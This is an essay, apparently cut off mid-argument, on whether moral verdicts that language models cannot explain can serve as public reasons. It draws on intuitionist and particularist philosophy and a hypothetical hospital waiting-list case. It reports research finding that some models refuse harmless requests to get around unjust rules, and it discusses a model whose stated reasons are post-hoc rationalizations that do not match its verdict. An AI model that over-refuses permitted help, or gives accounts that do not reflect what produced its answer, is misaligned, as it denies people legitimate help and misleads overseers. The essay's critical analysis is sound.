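# Moral Judgments That AI Systems Cannot Fully Explain, and Whether They Can Serve as Public Reasons

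## What is a moral judgment that an AI cannot put into words?

A moral judgment is inarticulable when the judge cannot state some or all of the grounds that actually produced it. People often make such judgments. For example, someone may see at once that a remark at a funeral was cruel but have trouble saying why. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, can be in a similar position, and people have begun to ask them for moral advice. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 studies of moral competence in language models and cites healthcare chatbots that advise on treatment as an example of models already used for ethical questions. People who receive such advice often hold power over others, so an unexplained judgment raises a political question as well as a question about knowledge.

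In a hypothetical case, the ethics board of a public hospital asks a language model to review a rule that removes patients from the transplant waiting list after two missed appointments. The model answers with high confidence that the rule is wrong, and gives three reasons: the rule falls hardest on patients who live far away or cannot get time off work, a missed appointment is weak evidence about how someone will look after a new organ, and the hospital removes people without hearing from them first.

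The board then removes the reasons one at a time. It describes a hospital that sends a car for every patient and covers lost wages, then a case where missed appointments predict failed transplants very well, then one where every patient gets a hearing. The verdict stays the same each time. When the board makes all three changes at once, the model still answers that the rule is wrong.

That last step carries most of the weight. Three reasons might each be enough alone, as three locks might each keep a door shut, and then removing any one of them would change nothing. With all three gone, the verdict on the rewritten rule has to rest on something else. (The rewriting could itself have introduced a new fault, so a careful board would try several wordings.)

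The board here is the model's overseer, a body with authority to check, correct or act on what an AI system says or does. It wants to fix the three faults and keep the rule. Organs are scarce, and a transplant that fails for lack of follow-up care uses up an organ that another patient needed.

Some philosophers would deny that the model has judged anything. Jacob Sparks, in *Machines and Moral Judgment*, separates judgments about what is right or good from outputs that merely matter morally, such as a risk score or a diagnosis. "This rule is wrong" has moral content. But Sparks also requires that the judge be able to stand back from its own motivations and ask whether acting on them would be right, and a system that had only learned to predict human moral judgments would not meet that requirement. The board faces the same difficulty whether or not the model meets it. The board has been given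 a verdict, which from here on means a judgment that a particular act, rule or policy is right, wrong or permissible.

### How training produces dispositions to judge

A language model is a neural network, a very long calculation whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, a program feeds the network a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, and the program adjusts the weights slightly to make the one that actually came next more probable. The program repeats this across an enormous body of writing, much of which consists of people praising, blaming, making excuses and arguing over whose fault something was. A network that predicts such passages well has picked up regularities in how people judge, without anyone having entered a moral rule.

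Researchers can find traces of this inside the finished networks. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, used five categories from moral psychology: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each category, they averaged a model's internal activity over short moral scenarios and subtracted the average for contrasting scenarios to get a direction in the model's internal space. They then ran human-labelled Reddit posts through the model and measured how far each post lay along that direction. In seven models that had undergone only pretraining, all 35 combinations of model and category separated moral posts from posts about mere social norms. The separation was often slight. The paper reports only that every combination scored above 0.55, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect sorting. *How Language Models Organize and Structure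 Moral Knowledge* (2026) cites compatible results from earlier work in the same series, in which moral content became readable early in pretraining and across nearly all of a network's layers.

The model is then trained on human ratings. Raters compare answers and mark the better one, and training adjusts the weights to make answers like it more likely. A rating records which answer the rater preferred but not why, so the training signal is the same whether the other answer was rejected as callous or as long-winded. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the whole process as a selection, in which pretraining teaches the network to simulate many characters and later training draws out and refines one of them, the assistant that users meet.

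Some developers add written principles. In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a long "constitution" for its model Claude, replacing an earlier list of standalone principles. The company now prefers to explain its reasons, because it wants the model to apply broad principles in new situations, but it keeps fixed prohibitions for a few very dangerous kinds of conduct. These grounds are written down, but they influence the model indirectly, through training that produces another set of weights. Claude uses the document to produce training material, including sample conversations, responses that fit the stated values and rankings of possible responses, and developers can train later versions on that material. Fortune (2026) also reported that the model criticises and revises its own answers in light of the principles during training.

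Training a model on a principle can also produce a disposition that doesn't match it. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar reports experiments in which users asked models for help getting around unjust, illegitimate or absurd rules, in cases built so that helping would harm nobody. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate whether or not the rule deserved obedience, while Claude and Google's Gemini were better at telling the two kinds of rule apart. Lazar's explanation, which is a conjecture, is that training a model to obey its own rules also makes it overzealous about making users obey theirs. If it is right, developers produced a general attitude to rules that they never meant to teach, and that attitude could affect how a model reviews a hospital's rule.

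Yu and colleagues found similar unevenness when they compared models before and after the later stages of training. In one Llama model the separation for care grew, while in one Qwen model it shrank for all five categories. They also shifted the models' internal activity along each direction, and the answers to a moral questionnaire changed roughly in proportion in 68 of 70 combinations of model and category. So a quantity inside the network can change the model's moral judgments even though nobody has put that quantity into words. It may still be possible to summarise a model's dispositions in a few principles, and a model can recite principles when asked, but its weights do not contain a list of principles in which it could look up why it judged as it did.

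### Cause, justification and account

When the board asks the model to explain its verdict, it could be asking for any of three things.

A board asking about an AI's verdict on a waiting-list rule might want the cause, meaning whatever made the difference to the output. One can describe a cause in terms of the case (the verdict would have changed if removed patients could return to the list) or in terms of the machinery. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) describes the machinery of 14 open models. In each, it identifies ten attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words to later ones, that affected the answer to moral prompts. Deleting these heads reduced the difference in how the models treated acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37 to 39 percent on 400 scenarios from a standard ethics test, compared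 with 1 to 3 percent for ten heads picked at random. The same heads played the same role in answers about bad manners, imprudence and poor reasoning. The models were small, with at most 14 billion weights, but the result illustrates that a correct description of the machinery can give a board no reason for or against the rule.

The board might instead want a justification, meaning the reasons that would show the rule to be wrong. These reasons do not depend on the model. If the rule puts people at a disadvantage for living far from the hospital, that counts against the rule whether or not it played a part in the model's calculation, and a patient's relative could have pointed it out.

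The board gets an account, which is the text the model produces when someone asks it why. An account is a faithful explanation if it names the factors that made the difference to the verdict, and a post-hoc rationalization if it was composed after the verdict and does not report what produced it. Readers cannot tell the two apart by how fluent the text is. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) points out that thoughtful-sounding moral text does not by itself reveal which internal features produced it, and researchers have had to devise separate tests of faithfulness. Lazar adds that current models can easily produce ad hoc justifications for any side of a problem. Most evaluations have not tested faithfulness. Of the 69 studies that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, all but one tested models on their verdicts, and 33 asked for a justification.

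A rationalization can still be a good justification. The model's three reasons may be excellent objections to the hospital's original rule even if none of them produced the model's judgment, and the board can weigh them on their merits. But the objections no longer apply to the repaired rule, which the model still labels "wrong", so nobody has a justification to examine for that second judgment.

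### How much is missing

"The model cannot say why" covers several conditions that call for different responses from the board.

- Unsaid grounds: the model could state them and has not, perhaps because the board asked for three reasons and there was a fourth. Asking again is enough.
- Unstatable weighing: the model can name every feature that mattered, such as the length of the wait, the severity of the illness and the finality of removal, but not how they combined to make the rule wrong instead of merely harsh.
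- Unnameable features: something about the case moves the verdict and the model cannot identify it. Its answers to "what else?" repeat the old reasons or supply new ones that fail the same test.
- Missing concepts: the verdict depends on a distinction for which people have no concept, so that even a perfectly candid model would have no words that the board could understand.

The first of these is not really inarticulacy. The others are, but they are easy to mistake for the first because a model that cannot name its grounds may still keep suggesting plausible ones. The boundaries also shift with the effort people put in, since an outsider can sometimes articulate what the model cannot. Suppose the board keeps varying the case and finds that the verdict changes whenever a removed patient can regain the old place on the list. The board has then named a feature that the model could not, and can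 debate whether permanent removal is too heavy a penalty for two missed appointments.

Missing concepts are the most speculative of the four. Yu and colleagues found directions that line up with human categories, but they built those directions from scenarios that people had already sorted into human categories. Their method therefore could not have found a moral distinction that people do not draw.

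### What citizens owe one another

If the board drops the rule, some patients will wait longer, and if it keeps the rule, others will lose their place. Either group may ask why. Political philosophers call the demand for a suitable answer "public reason". It requires those who use shared power to justify its use by considerations that the people subject to it can accept or assess as reasons.

The best-known version comes from the American philosopher John Rawls. Rawls (1997) observes in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* that free institutions normally lead people to hold conflicting religious, philosophical and moral doctrines. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, Rawls expected even careful and well-meaning people to keep disagreeing because evidence is complex, concepts are vague, and people weigh the same considerations differently and have different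 life experiences. Yet these people make laws for one another, and if each imposed the whole truth as they saw it, the losers would live under someone else's creed. Rawls therefore proposed a criterion of reciprocity, under which citizens exercise political power properly only when they sincerely think their reasons are sufficient and reasonably think that others, as free and equal citizens, might accept them.

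A public reason must be one that people can be expected to accept as free and equal citizens, not just understand. Rawls's example is Michael Servetus, who was burned for heresy in Calvin's Geneva in 1553. Servetus could understand why Calvin wanted him dead, but he could not be expected to accept Calvin's reason.

Rawls applied the requirement of public reason to constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice, and addressed it mainly to judges, officials and candidates for office. A hospital board is a borderline case at best. Other philosophers extend the requirement to every exercise of coercive power, or to all of social morality. A wider reading suits the waiting list better, because a public body is deciding who gets a chance to live and the patients have no other list to turn to. On any reading, the board rather than the model owes the patients reasons, but the model's output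 limits the reasons the board can give.

Philosophers disagree about how public a reason must be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* defines three standards, each stricter than the one before:

| Standard | The public must regard the reason as justified | Example from the waiting list |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligible | for the person who offers it, by that person's own standards | A board member opposes the rule because her scripture forbids turning away the sick |
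| Accessible | for the person who offers it, by common standards | A surgeon backs the rule because of follow-up data that a patients' group reads differently, by the same rules of evidence |
| Shareable | for every member of the public, by common standards | Losing a place on the list can cost a patient's life |

The "standards" here are the norms people use to assess a reason, such as rules of evidence and inference or shared political values like fairness. A reason is accessible if others can check it by standards they share, even if they end up rejecting it. Badano and Bonotti defend accessibility in *Rescuing Public Reason Liberalism's Accessibility Requirement*. They say the public checks a reason by looking for gross errors in how someone has applied the shared standards, such as ignoring a counterexample or giving almost no weight to an important value.

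The public can check the surgeon's argument about follow-up data in that way. It is hard to see what they would check in the model's verdict on the repaired rule, because the model has offered no consideration that could contain an error. The board might still treat the verdict as evidence that the rule has a fault nobody has found yet, or as a prompt to look again before voting. It might adopt the verdict because of where it came from, which is deference. Or the model's developers might decide that the model should not report such verdicts, at the risk that a board goes on applying a rule that is wrong. May the board be given such a verdict at all, and if so, what role may the verdict play in its decision?

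## What do particularists and intuitionists say can be known without a stated principle?

Two traditions in moral philosophy hold that people can judge well without deriving each judgment from a principle. Intuitionists think people can know some moral truths without inferring them from anything else. Particularists think sound moral judgment does not depend on a supply of general principles. Both views offer only a narrow defence of the model that called the repaired waiting-list rule wrong. Philosophers in both camps would not fault a judge for leaving out a principle that the judge never needed, but they expect the judge to see something about the case that makes the act wrong.

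### Ross on duties that conflict

The Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross gave intuitionism its best-known modern form. In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) considers someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose and could prevent a serious accident by not turning up. Nearly everyone would break the promise. Utilitarians say this is because preventing the accident does more good. Ross thinks the person has two separate duties, to keep promises and to relieve distress, and that relieving distress is more of a duty in these circumstances.

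Ross calls each of these a "prima facie duty", and apologises for the phrase because it suggests something that might vanish on a closer look. He means a real feature of the situation that counts for or against an act and would settle the matter if nothing else were relevant. Philosophers now usually call this a pro tanto reason. Ross lists fidelity (keeping promises and not lying), reparation, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and not injuring others, but doesn't claim the list is complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) counts only five as basic, since Ross goes on to treat justice and self-improvement as parts of a general duty to produce good.

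Ross uses arithmetic to argue that promises matter apart from their results. Suppose keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good for A, while breaking it would produce 1,001 units for B, who was promised nothing. Ross does not find it at all evident that one ought to break the promise. A utilitarian can reply that broken promises damage trust, so keeping this one yields 1,000 + x and breaking it yields 1,001 − y. Ross then raises the benefit to B to 1,000 + x + y + z, where z is as small as you like. Even after the damage y is subtracted, breaking the promise produces z more good than keeping it, so the utilitarian has to recommend breaking it. Ross doubts that people think about promises this way. He then imagines two men dying alone together, one of whom has made the other a promise. Breaking it could not weaken anybody else's trust in promises, but Ross suspects that anyone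 who thinks this removes the duty has not thought about what a promise is.

Even Ross, who thinks it is self-evident that promises bind, holds that people come to know this principle through particular cases. By "self-evident" he means that the principle needs no proof for someone who has "reached sufficient mental maturity" and given it enough attention, not that it is obvious to everyone immediately. He compares it to arithmetic. A child finds that two matches and two matches make four matches, then finds the same with balls on a wire, and eventually sees that two and two make four by their nature. In the same way, people first see that keeping one promise is right so far as it goes, then that keeping another is, and grasp the general principle by reflecting on such cases.

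None of this settles what to do when duties conflict. Ross's rough guidance is that keeping promises and repairing wrongs usually matter more than doing good in general, and that not injuring people matters more than helping them. Beyond that he sees no rules. He likens the decision to judging how beautiful a poem is on the whole, which nobody does by adding up its merits and faults. He quotes Aristotle's remark that the decision rests with perception, and calls this sense of our duty "highly fallible, but it is the only guide we have".

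Ross reserves the word "knowledge" for general moral principles, a point that people who cite him in defence of confident moral intuition tend to pass over. He considers a judgment about what to do in an actual situation to be only a considered opinion, because it is neither self-evident nor deduced from self-evident premises. A model that reasoned as Ross recommends could report to the hospital board that removing a patient from the list injures that patient, that wasting an organ injures another, and that the hospital has arguably made an implicit promise to the patients it accepted onto the list. It could add that the injury of removal seemed the gravest of these considerations, though it had no formula for weighing them. On Ross's view, it should not express high confidence in that judgment.

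### Audi and Huemer on needing no proof

Later intuitionists worked on the idea of self-evidence, which many readers of Ross had found hard to believe. The American philosopher Robert Audi, in *The Good in the Right* (2004), counts a proposition as self-evident when an adequate understanding of it is enough to justify believing it. Such a proposition need not be obvious. Most people have to stop and think before they see that a world without siblings would have no first cousins, yet once they understand the claim they need no further evidence. Moral principles could take far longer to understand, so a principle may be self-evident even if some people who have thought about it still doubt it.

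Audi also distinguishes between conclusions people infer from premises and conclusions they reach by reflecting on something as a whole. A reader may finish a letter convinced that the writer is insincere without having treated any sentence in it as a premise. This conviction can be reasonable, but the reader can usually go back and point to something in the letter, perhaps an apology that comes a paragraph too late.

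In *Ethical Intuitionism* (2005), Michael Huemer argues that it is reasonable to take things to be as they seem unless one has grounds for doubting it. He defines an intuition as the way something seems before one has reasoned about it. For example, it may seem that enjoyment is better than suffering. Huemer thinks all belief starts from how things seem, because even someone who demands an argument for every appearance can accept the premises of those arguments only because they seem true.

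Of the positions here, Huemer's comes closest to permitting what the model did. On his view, if a rule seems wrong to someone, that person has some justification for thinking it wrong, even before any particular feature comes to mind. But the justification belongs to the person to whom the rule seems wrong. The repaired rule may seem fine to the board members who have read it, and nobody knows whether anything seems any way at all to a language model. The board also has grounds for doubt, because the model gave three reasons and kept its verdict when none of them applied any longer. A person who noticed this in herself would have cause to wonder what she was reacting to.

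### Dancy and reasons that change sides

Ross gives no formula for weighing duties, but he thinks a duty, such as keeping a promise, always counts in favour of an act that fulfils it, even when something else counts for more. The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy denies this. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Moral Particularism*, describes the "holism of reasons", the claim that a feature counting in favour of something in one case may count for nothing, or against it, in another.

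His main example is about perception rather than morality. Something in front of me looks red, which is normally a reason to believe that it is red. But if I also believe that a drug I took earlier has swapped red and blue in my vision, its looking red is a reason to believe that it is blue. I have no remaining reason to think it red for the drug to outweigh. Reasons for action can reverse in the same way. An act's illegality usually counts against it, but for someone protesting against a law that meddles in private life, the illegality can be part of the reason to do it.

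A similar case can arise with the waiting list. A missed appointment is usually at least weak evidence that a patient will neglect aftercare. But if the clinic has told patients with a fever to stay at home, and a patient misses an appointment because of a fever, the absence is evidence that the patient follows medical instructions. A board that adopted the principle "missed appointments always count against a patient, at least a little" would get this case wrong.

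Particularists have terms for the different ways circumstances affect reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark. The humour is a reason to make the remark, provided the audience will appreciate it. The audience's receptiveness is a condition for the humour to count as a reason, rather than a second reason. If the remark would also be offensive, that may cancel the reason altogether, and the reason is stronger if the company is unduly gloomy.

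In a review of Dancy's *Ethics without Principles*, Chappell (2005) warns that particularism cannot just be the view that details matter, since everyone accepts that. The most extreme version claims that there are no true moral principles. The more cautious version, which Dancy calls perhaps the strongest defensible one, allows that there may be some but holds that good moral judgment does not depend on them.

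Critics mostly respond that Dancy has described the reasons too briefly. *Particularism and Moral Theory* (Cullity and Holton 2002) discusses sadistic pleasure. That I would enjoy doing something normally counts in favour of my doing it, but if what I would enjoy is somebody's humiliation, it counts against. A critic can say that the real reason in the ordinary case was that I would enjoy it *innocently*, and that innocent enjoyment always counts in favour. *Ethics without reasons?* (Crisp 2007) adds that Dancy's examples are not ultimate reasons, and that some considerations do look invariant, such as the fact that an act makes an animal suffer. Cullity himself holds that some considerations count in favour in one case and against in another, while others do not vary. That seems right, and a cautious particularist can accept it.

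Even if every reason can count for an act in one case and against it in another, there might still be true moral principles. Michael Ridge and Sean McKeever point out that Kant arguably treated happiness as counting in favour of an act when the moral law permits pursuing it and as counting for nothing otherwise. A sufficiently careful principle can include such exceptions. Dancy replies that if reasons work as he thinks, any principle that happened to hold would be a "cosmic accident". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Selim Berker raises a harder question. If no finite formula leads from the reasons in a case to the overall verdict, what does it mean to say that a reason "counts in favour" of anything? Particularists use the phrase constantly, and Berker argues that they have left it as a metaphor.

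### McDowell on what a kind person knows

John McDowell does not usually call himself a particularist, but particularists have relied heavily on his work. *Virtue and Reason* (McDowell 1979) starts from a person whom others can count on to be kind when kindness is called for. Unlike a lioness defending her cubs by instinct, this person acts because the situation requires it, and so must be aware that it does. McDowell describes this awareness as a reliable sensitivity, something like a perceptual capacity, and regards what it delivers as knowledge. The kind person need not be articulate or even have the concept of kindness. She may think of what she does only as "the thing to do", leaving an observer to classify it.

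A genuinely kind person must also be able to tell when one person's right to an act matters more than the upset it will cause someone else. Since any virtue can conflict with any other in this way, McDowell concludes that the virtues are aspects of a single complex sensitivity.

McDowell thinks it implausible that a mature moral outlook could be reduced to rules. However subtle the rules, applying them mechanically will sometimes seem wrong even to the person who wrote them, and not necessarily because that person has changed their mind. This argument appeals to experience, and someone determined to codify morality can always respond by adding another clause. McDowell therefore spends much of the paper on the suspicion behind that determination, that a person judging without a formula cannot really be doing the same thing from one case to the next.

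McDowell borrows an example from Wittgenstein. A pupil learning to add 2 writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1,000, then writes 1,004 and 1,008 and insists that he is carrying on exactly as before. His answers up to 1,000 fitted both the rule as his teachers understood it and whatever he was doing. The statement "I'm adding 2 each time" would also have fitted both, so his ability to state the rule did not guarantee that he would continue as they expected. People are nonetheless confident that others will not go on like this. Following the American philosopher Stanley Cavell, McDowell traces this confidence to the ways of reacting that people share, including their sense of what is similar to what. On his view, arithmetic depends on these shared reactions as much as ethics does. If so, the lack of a formula in ethics cannot by itself show that people invent their moral judgments case by case.

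When two people disagree about whether an act was cruel, one of them may end up saying "Don't you see?" McDowell holds that there can be something to see even if she has no general formula in mind that she has failed to put into words. He also thinks the conversation can continue. She can describe the act again so that a different detail stands out, or talk about why people have the concept of cruelty at all. These are still arguments, even though her opponent could resist them without being irrational.

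If McDowell's reasoning works, it removes one objection to judgment without a formula, but it does not show that any particular judge has the sensitivity he describes. To show that, one needs some independent reason to trust the judge.

### Can people see that an act is cruel?

Talk of sensitivity can lead to a stronger claim, that people can literally perceive moral qualities. A mourner at a funeral seems to hear that a remark is cruel, much as she might hear that a singer is flat, without having to work it out.

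The comparison is a good one, but it establishes only that someone can get the right answer without consciously consulting a rule, which does not especially favour particularism. Ridge and McKeever observe that people can also just see that a sentence is ungrammatical, even though grammar has rules. Audi defends a perceptual account in *Moral Perception* (2013) and remains committed to principles.

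Perception also seems to need something to perceive, and the hospital board wants to know whether to adopt a rule before anybody has lost a place under it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a general difficulty for the perceptual account, which has to cover choices people have not yet made and cases they have only imagined. It also mentions a constraint, accepted by philosophers on nearly every side, that a wrong act must be wrong because of other features someone could specify, and not as a brute fact. Generalists, who oppose the particularists, argue from these two points that "seeing" that an act is wrong amounts to knowing, without observation, that certain features make it wrong. Dancy accepts this but maintains that the knowledge concerns only the case at hand. This commits him to knowledge of contingent facts that does not come from observation, which many philosophers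 find odd.

### When the board asks why

Suppose the board presses two models about the repaired rule, and that one of them answers in Ross's manner and the other in Dancy's.

The Rossian model names the duties at stake and says which seemed to it most pressing. The board can check a good deal of this. It can ask whether removal really injures patients, and whether the hospital ever promised them anything. At the end there is a judgment of weight that the model cannot derive, and the board may weigh things differently. (Whether a public body may rely on a weighing like that is a question for political philosophy, and a difficult one.)

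The Dancyan model also identifies features of the case. Its answer might be that the rule is too harsh because removal is permanent, but this doesn't imply that permanence will count against the next rule the board sends it. Dancy compares a person's grasp of a moral concept to knowing the word "and", which usually joins two things but does something else in "two and two make four" or in "And what do you think you are doing?" A competent speaker understands all these uses without a definition that covers them. Similarly, an experienced moral judge knows a range of differences that cruelty or permanence can make.

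The Dancyan model can still argue. Dancy writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that two particularists who disagree can do more than repeat how things look to them, because each can bring in a simpler case. The model might describe a school that expels any pupil after two absences and never readmits one. If the board finds that harsh, and finds that the harshness comes from the lack of any way back, it has been shown how permanence can matter. Kuusela's *A Particularist Account of Moral Principles* discusses an objection by Rebecca Stangl that bears on this kind of argument. Dancy treats moral principles as a sort of checklist, reminders of what can matter, and Stangl objects that a reminder that something *can* matter gives little reason to think that it *does* matter in the case at hand. Kuusela answers that a single case can suggest a principle and create a presumption in its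 favour, and that people can then examine separately whether the principle is true. This is a reasonable way for the board to proceed. It can take from the school example that permanence may matter, and then examine whether it does in the case of its own rule.

Both models have named a feature. Neither Dancy nor Ross would allow a model that could not do so to claim that an act is wrong and that nothing in particular makes it wrong. Dancy reads the sentence "That is stealing, and therefore you should not do it" as reporting that a reason is present and stating what it is. If one deletes "that is stealing", there is nothing left to report. Ross holds that an act's rightness or wrongness depends on its whole nature, and that a person judges the act by studying that nature as fully as possible.

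The phrase "the model cannot say why" can cover four conditions, which fare very differently by these standards. Grounds that the model has left unsaid need no theory. Both traditions readily accommodate weighing that cannot be stated. Ross describes such weighing in his account of conflicting duties, and Dancy and McDowell agree that no formula does the weighing.

Particularists and intuitionists give hardly any support to the idea that moral knowledge can rest on features no one can name. McDowell's inarticulate kind person lacks a word for the virtue, but she can see the fact that matters. In one of McDowell's cases, someone misses a pleasant party to talk to a friend, and what stands out for her is that the friend is in trouble and open to being comforted. She could say so if asked. Ross does discuss features that nobody has identified, but he treats them as a reason to be less sure.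 He says every act will probably affect many people in ways we know nothing about, and he concludes that we are never certain an act is right or wrong.

Appealing to concepts that humans lack does not help either. McDowell requires that an observer be able to share, or at least comprehend, what stands out for the virtuous person. He allows that an outsider can do this, but only if the two ways of thinking have enough affinity. A distinction that no human could grasp would not meet that condition.

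So far, the model's verdict on the repaired rule appears to rest on features that cannot be named. Neither particularism nor intuitionism supports the verdict unless the board, through its own variations, finds the feature that the model could not name.

### Objections to trusting intuition

People's intuitions conflict, and an intuitionist seems to have little to offer someone who does not share theirs. Ross admits that if readers doubt that promises create claims, he "can only ask them to reflect again". Anyone with the opposite conviction could make the same request. Intuitionists usually reply that they count very little as self-evident. Two people who disagree about lying to a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding may still agree that lying counts against an act, and disagree only about how much. This is a fair defence of Ross's principles, but a much weaker defence of verdicts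 like the one the hospital board has been given, because it moves the disagreement to questions on which Ross claims only fallible opinion.

Ross also has trouble saying whose intuitions to consult. He calls the convictions of "thoughtful and well-educated people" the data of ethics, comparable to sense-perceptions in natural science. Elsewhere, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, he appeals to the "plain man" and faults his rivals for contradicting what plain men think. Being very strict about whose convictions count would weaken that objection, and the stricter he is, the less agreement among those people proves.

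A debunking argument challenges an intuition by pointing to its origin. If a process would have produced a conviction whether or not it was true, then having the conviction is no evidence that it is true. Ross himself suggested that inquiry into the history of moral beliefs might show some of our strongest repulsions to be relics of a forgotten system of totems and fetishes. Peter Singer has since pressed this kind of argument against moral beliefs that people take to be fundamental. The usual reply is that debunking has to be selective, because showing that a taboo has misled people requires some other moral conviction by which to recognise the mistake. Ross already thinks people should discard convictions this way, when they conflict with others that stand up better to reflection. In *Revisionary Intuitionism* (2008), Huemer partly accepts the criticism and argues that intuitions differ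 in how open they are to bias and that some of the abstract ones are safer.

This argument is easier to support for a language model, because people can find out in some detail how the model acquired its dispositions. Lazar conjectures that training some models to obey their own rules also made them too inclined to favour other people obeying theirs. If this is correct, it provides a debunking explanation for those models' verdicts in favour of a rule. The verdict on the waiting list goes against the rule, so debunking it would require a different explanation.

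In *Moral Particularism: Wrong and Bad* (2000), the British philosopher Brad Hooker objects to particularism because people need to be able to rely on one another. He argues that if we knew only that a stranger was a particularist, it would be hard to rely on her promise, since she might decide that in this instance it counted for nothing. The worry is greater for a hospital, which has to tell patients in advance what will make them lose their place.

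A particularist can answer that people predict each other without formulas all the time. Margaret Little, as Kuusela explains, thinks mature judges have seen enough cases to presume that stabbing someone is cruel, while knowing that the presumption can fail. McKeever and Ridge argue that a person could judge well across a full range of new cases only if the features that matter, and the conditions that alter them, were finite in number and worked in regular ways. In that case there are principles, even if nobody has written them down. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue similarly that people could not learn moral words unless the acts they apply to had something in common. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* reports Dancy's reply that learners could pick up typical features, as they do with "bird", even if no feature is shared by every instance.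 Other philosophers answer McKeever and Ridge with a weaker claim, that moral wisdom is a skill that extends a long way but can still fail in entirely new circumstances. That is believable, and it should worry anyone who wants to use such a skill on cases unlike any it was learned from.

Robert Cummins raises the most damaging of these objections in *Reflection on Reflective Equilibrium* (1998), where he asks how anyone could calibrate intuition. Before trusting a telescope aimed at the moon, a sceptic can point it at something on earth and walk over to check. There is no similar check on a moral intuition. If people had another way of finding out what is right, they could calibrate their intuitions against it, but they would no longer need the intuitions.

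Intuitionists have two replies. Ross says that we have no more direct access to rightness than thinking about it, and that moral convictions can correct one another as perceptions do. Others point out that nobody has calibrated eyesight or memory as a whole either, since every test of eyesight relies on someone's eyes at some stage, and that a standard that rules out every source of knowledge is no special threat to ethics. But eyesight can be checked in a way that intuition can't, because a person who misjudges a step may fall. Moral convictions could support one another perfectly and all be mistaken, without any such accident to reveal the error. The objection shows that a sense of certainty is no substitute for a record of having been right, though it doesn't show that people should give up their intuitions, which they could hardly do.

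### Judges who were brought up differently

Most of these defences assume something about who is judging. Audi's definition mentions only understanding and Huemer's principle mentions only how things seem, so the wording of neither excludes a machine. Whether they apply to a language model depends on whether it understands anything, for Audi's definition, or whether anything seems to it to be so, for Huemer's principle. Dancy has described the good judge as having a "contentless ability" to discern what matters when it matters. One could attribute such an ability to anything, and the description doesn't help us tell who has it.

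Ross relies more on the judge's history. His judges are mature and well-educated, and he thinks their convictions come from many generations of moral reflection, which have developed a very delicate sense of moral distinctions. The written record contains prejudices as well as that reflection, so a language model doesn't necessarily have a better claim to the results than a living person does, even though it has trained on more of the record than anyone could read. Ross trusts the convictions that remain after people compare them and reject those that fail, and he gives no reason to think that predicting the next word, or learning which of two answers a rater preferred, sorts convictions in the same way.

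McDowell relies most heavily on upbringing. He finds it remarkable that a child can see a few examples, hear a little about why each was the thing to do, and then go on correctly to new cases. He says this happens "against a background of common human nature and shared forms of life". The teaching can be sparse because the child already reacts to things much as the teacher does. A language model, by contrast, learns from billions of pages of examples and has this background only to the extent that people have written it down. That may be enough, and McDowell says nothing that rules it out or supports it. A model's agreement with us so far would not settle the question, because the pupil who wrote 1,004 after 1,000 had also agreed with everyone up to that point.

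McDowell mentions in passing that a scientific argument, based on the mechanism that produces the behaviour, could also make us confident that someone will not suddenly diverge. He thinks this would miss part of what we expect of a person. We expect a pupil not only to write 1,002 after 1,000, but also to still see this as the same thing he was doing before. A hospital board might settle for knowing that the model's verdicts will not suddenly start following an unfamiliar rule. To establish even that from the mechanism, someone would have to look inside the network and find out what it has learned to respond to.

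## Do trained networks judge moral cases without principles?

A neural network can learn to sort cases correctly without being given a rule for sorting them. Critics had objected that particularists cannot explain how people acquire moral concepts, and Jonathan Dancy replied in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999). According to the philosopher Marcello Guarini, Dancy suggested that artificial neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without moral rules. Such a network does follow rules of a kind, including the procedure that adjusts its weights, but none of them is about promises or harm.

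### Churchland on moral skill

In *Rules*, the philosopher Paul Churchland defends a fuller theory of the same sort. He thinks a person's moral knowledge consists in the strengths of the connections between her neurons, which experience has adjusted over many years. To explain how connections can hold knowledge, he describes a toy network that recognises emotions in pictures of faces. Each picture sets the activity of 4,096 cells. Each of these connects to all 80 cells in a second layer, which makes 327,680 connections of varying strength. The second layer then activates one of five final cells, each standing for an emotion. Learning adjusts the connections until a smiling face activates the cell for happiness, but the network never contains a sentence that defines a smile.

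On Churchland's theory, people judge a situation by matching it to a prototype, a typical kind of case that they have met many times. He imagines a child who sees a classmate, Johnny, sneaking a banana out of Michael's lunch bag. She immediately sees this as theft, and expects that the banana belongs to Michael and that a noisy quarrel will soon follow. These expectations come from the prototype, so the wrong prototype can badly mislead her, as it would if Michael had stolen the banana from Johnny earlier. She corrects herself when enough details fail to fit and a better prototype replaces the first.

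Churchland gives several reasons for thinking that moral judgment depends little on rules. Adult chimpanzees chide juveniles who steal food from infants, although chimpanzees have no language to state a rule in. An aunt in Churchland's family lost all her language in a stroke, yet she still comforted crying children and shared out pastries fairly. A skilled basketball player cannot make a novice skilled by telling him what to do. These examples show that people can act well without consulting rules stated in words. They are weaker evidence that no rules are involved, because people may follow rules they cannot state, as the comparison with grammar suggested. The aunt had also had a lifetime of moral conversation before her stroke.

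### The argument from patterns

The challenge to Dancy came from Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith, whose chapter *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* appeared in print in 2000, a year after Dancy's reply. Their argument goes roughly like this:

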